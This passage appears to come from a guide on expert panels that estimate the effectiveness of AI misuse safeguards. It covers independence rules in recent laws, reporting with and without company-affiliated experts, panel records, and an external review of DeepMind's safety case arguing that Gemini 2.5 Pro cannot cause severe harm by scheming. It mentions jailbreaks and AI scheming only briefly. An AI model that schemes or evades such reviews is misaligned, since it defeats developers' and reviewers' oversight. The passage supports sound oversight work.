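The EU's Code of Practice is one of several recent laws and codes that deal with the independence of people who assess AI systems. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" conduct model evaluations, as Charnock and colleagues quote the code. According to Brundage and colleagues, the requirement applies at least as far as companies can find qualified assessors, and also covers monitoring after release. The requirement seems to cover a red team that tests the model, but not a panel that estimates how many people will attempt an attack.

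Illinois' SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. The audits begin in 2028, and Kalkar and colleagues report that auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers. Developers must also publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how well measures against those risks work. A company that uses an outside panel for these assessments might therefore have to describe it, but the disclosure requirement doesn't determine who may sit on the panel.

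California's AB 1405, enacted in September 2026, creates a state registry that AI auditors must join by 2029. A companion law, SB 813, lets organisations apply for official status as independent verifiers if they can show expertise, independence and documented methods. SB 813 doesn't require developers to use these verifiers.

None of the provisions these papers describe sets independence rules for experts who supply estimates. A company could apparently hire a financially independent auditor and still rely on an access share estimated entirely by its own shareholders. It could close this gap voluntarily by adding rules for its panels to its published safety framework.

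### Reporting results with and without affiliated experts

If people with a tie to the company do give estimates, the analyst should show how much difference they make. Suppose two affiliated experts both put the access share at 0.05, while four outsiders say 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5. With the running example's other numbers unchanged, simple means give:

| Estimates included | Mean access share | Residual uplift (successes a year) |
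|---|---|---|
| Two affiliated experts | 0.05 | 3 |
| Four outsiders | 0.40 | 24 |
| All six | 0.28 | 17 |

The company should report all three results, because someone who saw only the combined figure of 17 wouldn't know whether the affiliated experts had changed the decision. With a threshold of 10, the company could release the model based on the affiliated experts' figures alone, but not on either of the other results. With a threshold of 20, including the two affiliated experts would change the decision from no to yes.

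If nine affiliated experts had said 0.05 instead of two, the combined figure would be about 9.5. The company could then release the model, even though no outside expert had changed their estimate.

The gap between 3 and 24 shows how much the result depends on who was asked. Like the earlier disagreement between engineers and red teamers, it doesn't measure bias. It could be partly luck. If the experts' employers had nothing to do with their answers, the two affiliated experts would still be the two lowest of the six about one time in 15. They may also have relied on the same company data, in which case their agreement adds little evidence.

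The analyst can at least check whether one unusual outsider is responsible for the gap. Leaving out each outsider in turn gives a residual uplift between 22 and 26 for the remaining three, so no single outsider explains it.

The next step is to show the outsiders whatever evidence supports 0.05 and let them estimate again. If their average falls to 0.15, the residual uplift is 9, and the case for release no longer depends on trusting the company's staff. If the company can't or won't share the evidence, it should base its decision on the outsiders' figure of 24.

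The company should commit to that rule before anyone gives an estimate, with an exception for bad news. If the insiders give a higher access share than the outsiders, the company should find out why before going ahead.

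## Recording the panel's choices and having outsiders check them

A reviewer who receives an access share of 0.25 and nothing else can't tell whether six people studied the evidence or one person guessed. To judge the number, the reviewer needs to know how the organisers chose the panel and what each expert did.

### The minimum record

Similarly, reports on the panels that write medical treatment guidelines often leave out how the organisers chose the members, what backgrounds the members had and how many answered in each round. Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024), in *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, offer a checklist of 35 items to report. The items include who selected the panel, how many invitations they sent, what evidence the panel saw, what conflicts of interest the members and organisers had, and what part the funder played.

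The checklist is for health research, and for panels that try to reach agreement. It asks about panel members' backgrounds in general, which may be enough if everyone votes on everything. A safeguard panel should also record who answered which question and what qualified them to answer it. For the access share in the running example, the record might look like this, with R1 to R4 standing for red teamers and C1 and C2 for crime analysts:

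| Item | Entry for the access share |
|---|---|
| Who chose the panel | A university team, for a fixed fee from the company |
| Invitations | 30 sent; 6 accepted, 7 were too busy, 4 objected to the confidentiality terms, 13 didn't reply |
| Who answered | R1–R4, C1 and C2; four biologists declined the question |
| Qualifications for this number | R1–R4: at least six weeks each testing released models; C1 and C2: tracking how long plots last |
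| Ties and payments | Same fee for all; R3 did paid testing for the company last year |
| Information seen | Red-team report and ban records; only R1 and R2 read the full list of test requests |
| First answers | R: 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.20; C: 0.40, 0.65 |
| Second answers | R: 0.10, 0.15, 0.15, 0.20; C: 0.40, 0.50 |
| Dissent | C2 thinks attackers will share jailbreaks, which the test didn't cover |

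The average fell from 0.30 to 0.25 between rounds, which lowers the residual uplift from 18 extra successful attacks a year to 15. A reviewer would notice that R3, who has worked for the company, halved their estimate. R3 may have had a good reason, so the record should include each expert's reasons. EFSA collects a reason with each number where practical and keeps the raw answers from every round. In its invented food example, one expert supports an upper limit with "I have checked our logs and found this extreme value", while another explains a median with "I guess". Without these reasons, a reviewer couldn't tell which number was based on evidence.

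The record should also show who left. Gattrell and colleagues invited 133 people to join the panel that helped develop their checklist. Of these, 72 agreed to take part, but only 58, 54 and 51 completed the first, second and third rounds. In the running example, if C2 had left after the first round, the second average would have been 0.20. Anyone who saw only the averages might think the discussion had changed people's minds more than it did. Discarding C2's answer as an outlier would have the same effect, so the record also needs to list anything the organisers removed or changed.

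Gattrell and colleagues give a good example of this openness. To enter the checklist, an item needed at least 80% support in two rounds. An item on the role of patients and the public got 87.5%, then 73.1%, then 76%. The organisers voted unanimously to restore it anyway and explained why. Readers who disagree can discount that item because they know whose decision it was.

The record needs a separate entry for dissent because an expert may object to the question rather than to the estimate. C2, for example, objects that the red team tested the wrong thing. EFSA includes participants' complaints about the result in the final documentation.

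### Publishing it without exposing people or hazards

Some experts will take part only if nobody can connect them with their estimates. A freelance red teamer, for instance, may not want a future client to read that they put its access share at 0.5. The organisers can publish the members' names in one list and their answers under codes in another, but readers may still match the two if the panel is small. If only one named member has done paid work for the company, and the entry for code R3 discloses such work, readers can tell who R3 is.

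Even publishing only averages can reveal one expert's estimate. The average access share is 0.25 with all six experts and 0.27 without R3, so anyone who knows both figures can calculate that R3's estimate was $6 \times 0.25 - 5 \times 0.27 = 0.15$. The organisers could instead give the full record to a reviewer who has agreed to keep it confidential. The reviewer could then state publicly that leaving out the one member with a tie doesn't change the decision, since the residual uplift stays above the threshold of 10 either way.

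Someone outside the company should keep the list that matches names to codes. In the medical project, the survey software assigned the codes, and only the organisers who ran the survey could see the full list of members. Experts should also be able to check their own entries before publication, because whoever summarises their reasons can easily misstate them.

Hazardous material should go in a separate annex. For the access share, the annex would contain the test requests, any working jailbreaks and any expert's reasons that describe them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers who withhold evidence say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. The public record could therefore show that R1 and R2 read the requests, that the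 other four relied on a general description, and that a named reviewer has compared the description with the requests.

The company could still withhold embarrassing information by calling it hazardous. Charnock and colleagues want developers to give embedded evaluators any information they request unless there is a specific reason to refuse, and to tell the evaluators that reason. A panel's reviewer could ask for the same terms and publish how many requests the company refused.

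### When expert assessment supports itself

Even a complete record doesn't show that the estimates are right. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, each claim rests on narrower claims or on evidence. One claim is that the threat model experts estimate the parameters "conservatively", meaning that any errors should make the risk look larger than it is. The only evidence listed for this claim is "Expert assessment".

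This step is circular if the same experts make the estimate and judge whether it is cautious enough. Suppose they estimate that there will be 1,000 attempts a year. If a reviewer asks how the company knows that this figure is cautious enough, and the company replies that the experts think it is, the reviewer has learned nothing new. Clymer and colleagues don't specify that different people should make the second judgement.

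"Expert assessment" is also the only evidence for three other claims: that the test requests are representative, that the uplift model's assumptions are cautious, and that the assumptions in the simulation of a sudden jailbreak are cautious. The first claim has the same problem, because threat model experts also write the test requests. By contrast, Clymer and colleagues list five pieces of evidence that the red team is competent and motivated. They offer the safety case only as an example, but a developer who used it as a template could easily leave the same gap.

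A reviewer without expertise can check part of the claim against the earlier table of answers that favour release. For example, if the experts raised the success rate without AI to be on the safe side, they moved it in the wrong direction.

To find out whether the numbers themselves are cautious, the reviewer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the original experts. One option is to have a second group estimate the same quantities without seeing the first group's answers. If the reviewer only asks the second group whether 1,000 attempts is a cautious figure, its members may agree out of politeness or because they have no better number. If they independently give a median of 1,400, the first group's figure probably isn't cautious. The organisers of the first panel shouldn't choose the second, because they may recruit more people who think like the first group.

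Measurement is better than expert assessment where it is possible. The laboratory trial described earlier showed that forecasters had overestimated how often novices would succeed without AI, which was not cautious because it makes AI's uplift look smaller. But they had also overestimated how much AI would help by a wide margin, so their overall view of uplift was cautious. More expert assessment could not have established either point.

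The company can also use later events to check how cautious its experts are. It could ask them for figures that they are 90% sure won't be exceeded, such as the number of new jailbreaks next month or the number of banned users who return. Out of 20 such limits, about two should turn out too low. If the forecasts are independent, five or more would be too low by chance only about 4% of the time, so a reviewer who saw five would have good reason to doubt that the experts are cautious.

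These checks help little with estimates of the number of attempted biological attacks, because nobody can measure that number and later events will hardly test the estimates. The only check available is to ask a second group, which may share the first group's mistakes. The safety case should present such an estimate as the judgement of people identified by name or code, give the range of their answers, and drop the claim that the estimate is conservative.

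### What happened when outsiders reviewed a safety case

Barrett and colleagues tried out external review on a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. DeepMind argued that the model lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The reviewers didn't collect estimates of how well any safeguard works, so their work is useful here only as an example of how outsiders can check a developer's reasoning.

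The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the project for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Between them they knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. Barrett and colleagues say more about these skills than about how they recruited the team. For future reviews, they recommend first appointing an experienced leader, who then picks people suited to the specific claims and evidence.

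The reviewers worked mainly from public documents. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they wouldn't influence each other. They then divided the work of checking the logic, reading the cited sources and looking for ways the model could cause harm. Finally, they wrote three counter-arguments.

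Several of the gaps they found could also occur in an elicitation:

- DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply their own definition.
- "Internal deployment" could have meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees.
- DeepMind described the support for one premise as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short analogy with the oversight of human employees.
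- The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research.

The third gap is probably the easiest to miss in a panel's estimate. An access share "based on red-team data" may depend mostly on one person's guess about how patient attackers are. The reviewer has to read the source and work out how much of the number comes from that data.

Barrett and colleagues credit their structured method, Assurance 2.0, with helping them find these problems, but Bloomfield helped develop it, so their assessment isn't independent. The team had also spotted many of the problems on first reading, although its members had studied the method the week before. Members with more experience of AI, model testing and safety assurance found more at that stage. One team with no comparison group can't show whether the method or the choice of reviewers mattered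 more, but it would be risky to rely on inexperienced people using a checklist.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers try to show that the system is unsafe, to counter the developer's tendency to look for confirmation. Reviewers should also do some of the analysis themselves before they read the developer's version. On a safeguard panel, a reviewer could write down what expertise each estimate requires before looking at who made it. The developer should say which parts of its argument are weakest and what changes to the model would invalidate the argument. Barrett and colleagues would also have preferred more discussion with DeepMind. They say they could then have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information, instead of spending time reconstructing it.

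The company can still ignore a good review. Charnock and colleagues want developers to publish which of an embedded evaluator's recommendations they will adopt and to report their progress. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. The same arrangement would suit a review of a panel, particularly if the reviewer thinks the company has released a model based on a bad estimate.

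### Warning signs

A reviewer with only a day could start with the questions that nobody from the relevant field answered, such as an access share estimated only by biologists. EFSA treats unanswered questions as a sign that the organisers should look at their recruitment again. Reviewers should also be suspicious if every member of a panel of biologists, red teamers and crime analysts answered every question, because some of them were probably guessing. The reviewer can compare each expert's qualifications with the exact wording of the question, then ask two people from the right field for their own estimates before showing them the panel's.

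Another bad sign is that every figure about the safeguard comes from one employer. This can be hard to see if the experts work for different organisations. For example, an academic and a freelance red teamer may both have taken their figure for the delay after a ban from the same company presentation. The reviewer should therefore trace each figure to its original source and have an outsider recount a sample of the records or repeat part of the test.

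Refusals matter if they follow a pattern. Suppose ten of the 30 people invited in the running example were former employees of the company, and none of them accepted. If former employees were as likely to accept as anyone else, all six places would still go to other people about 7% of the time, so the pattern doesn't prove anything is wrong. But the reviewer should write to the former employees, without going through the company, and ask why they refused. If several say they couldn't have spoken freely, the panel has probably missed important evidence.

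Finally, the reviewer should leave out each profession in turn, and then each employer, to see whether the decision changes. In the record above, the four red teamers' estimates of the access share average 0.15, and the two crime analysts' average 0.45. Without the analysts, the residual uplift is 9 and the company can release its model. Without the red teamers, it is 27. The two groups may disagree without either being biased, because red teamers know how hard the classifier is to beat and analysts know how long attackers persist. The reviewer can check by asking each group only about the part it knows. If the red teamers say that evasion takes 30 days, and the analysts say that 30% of attackers would keep trying for that long, the access share is 0.3 and the residual uplift is 18.
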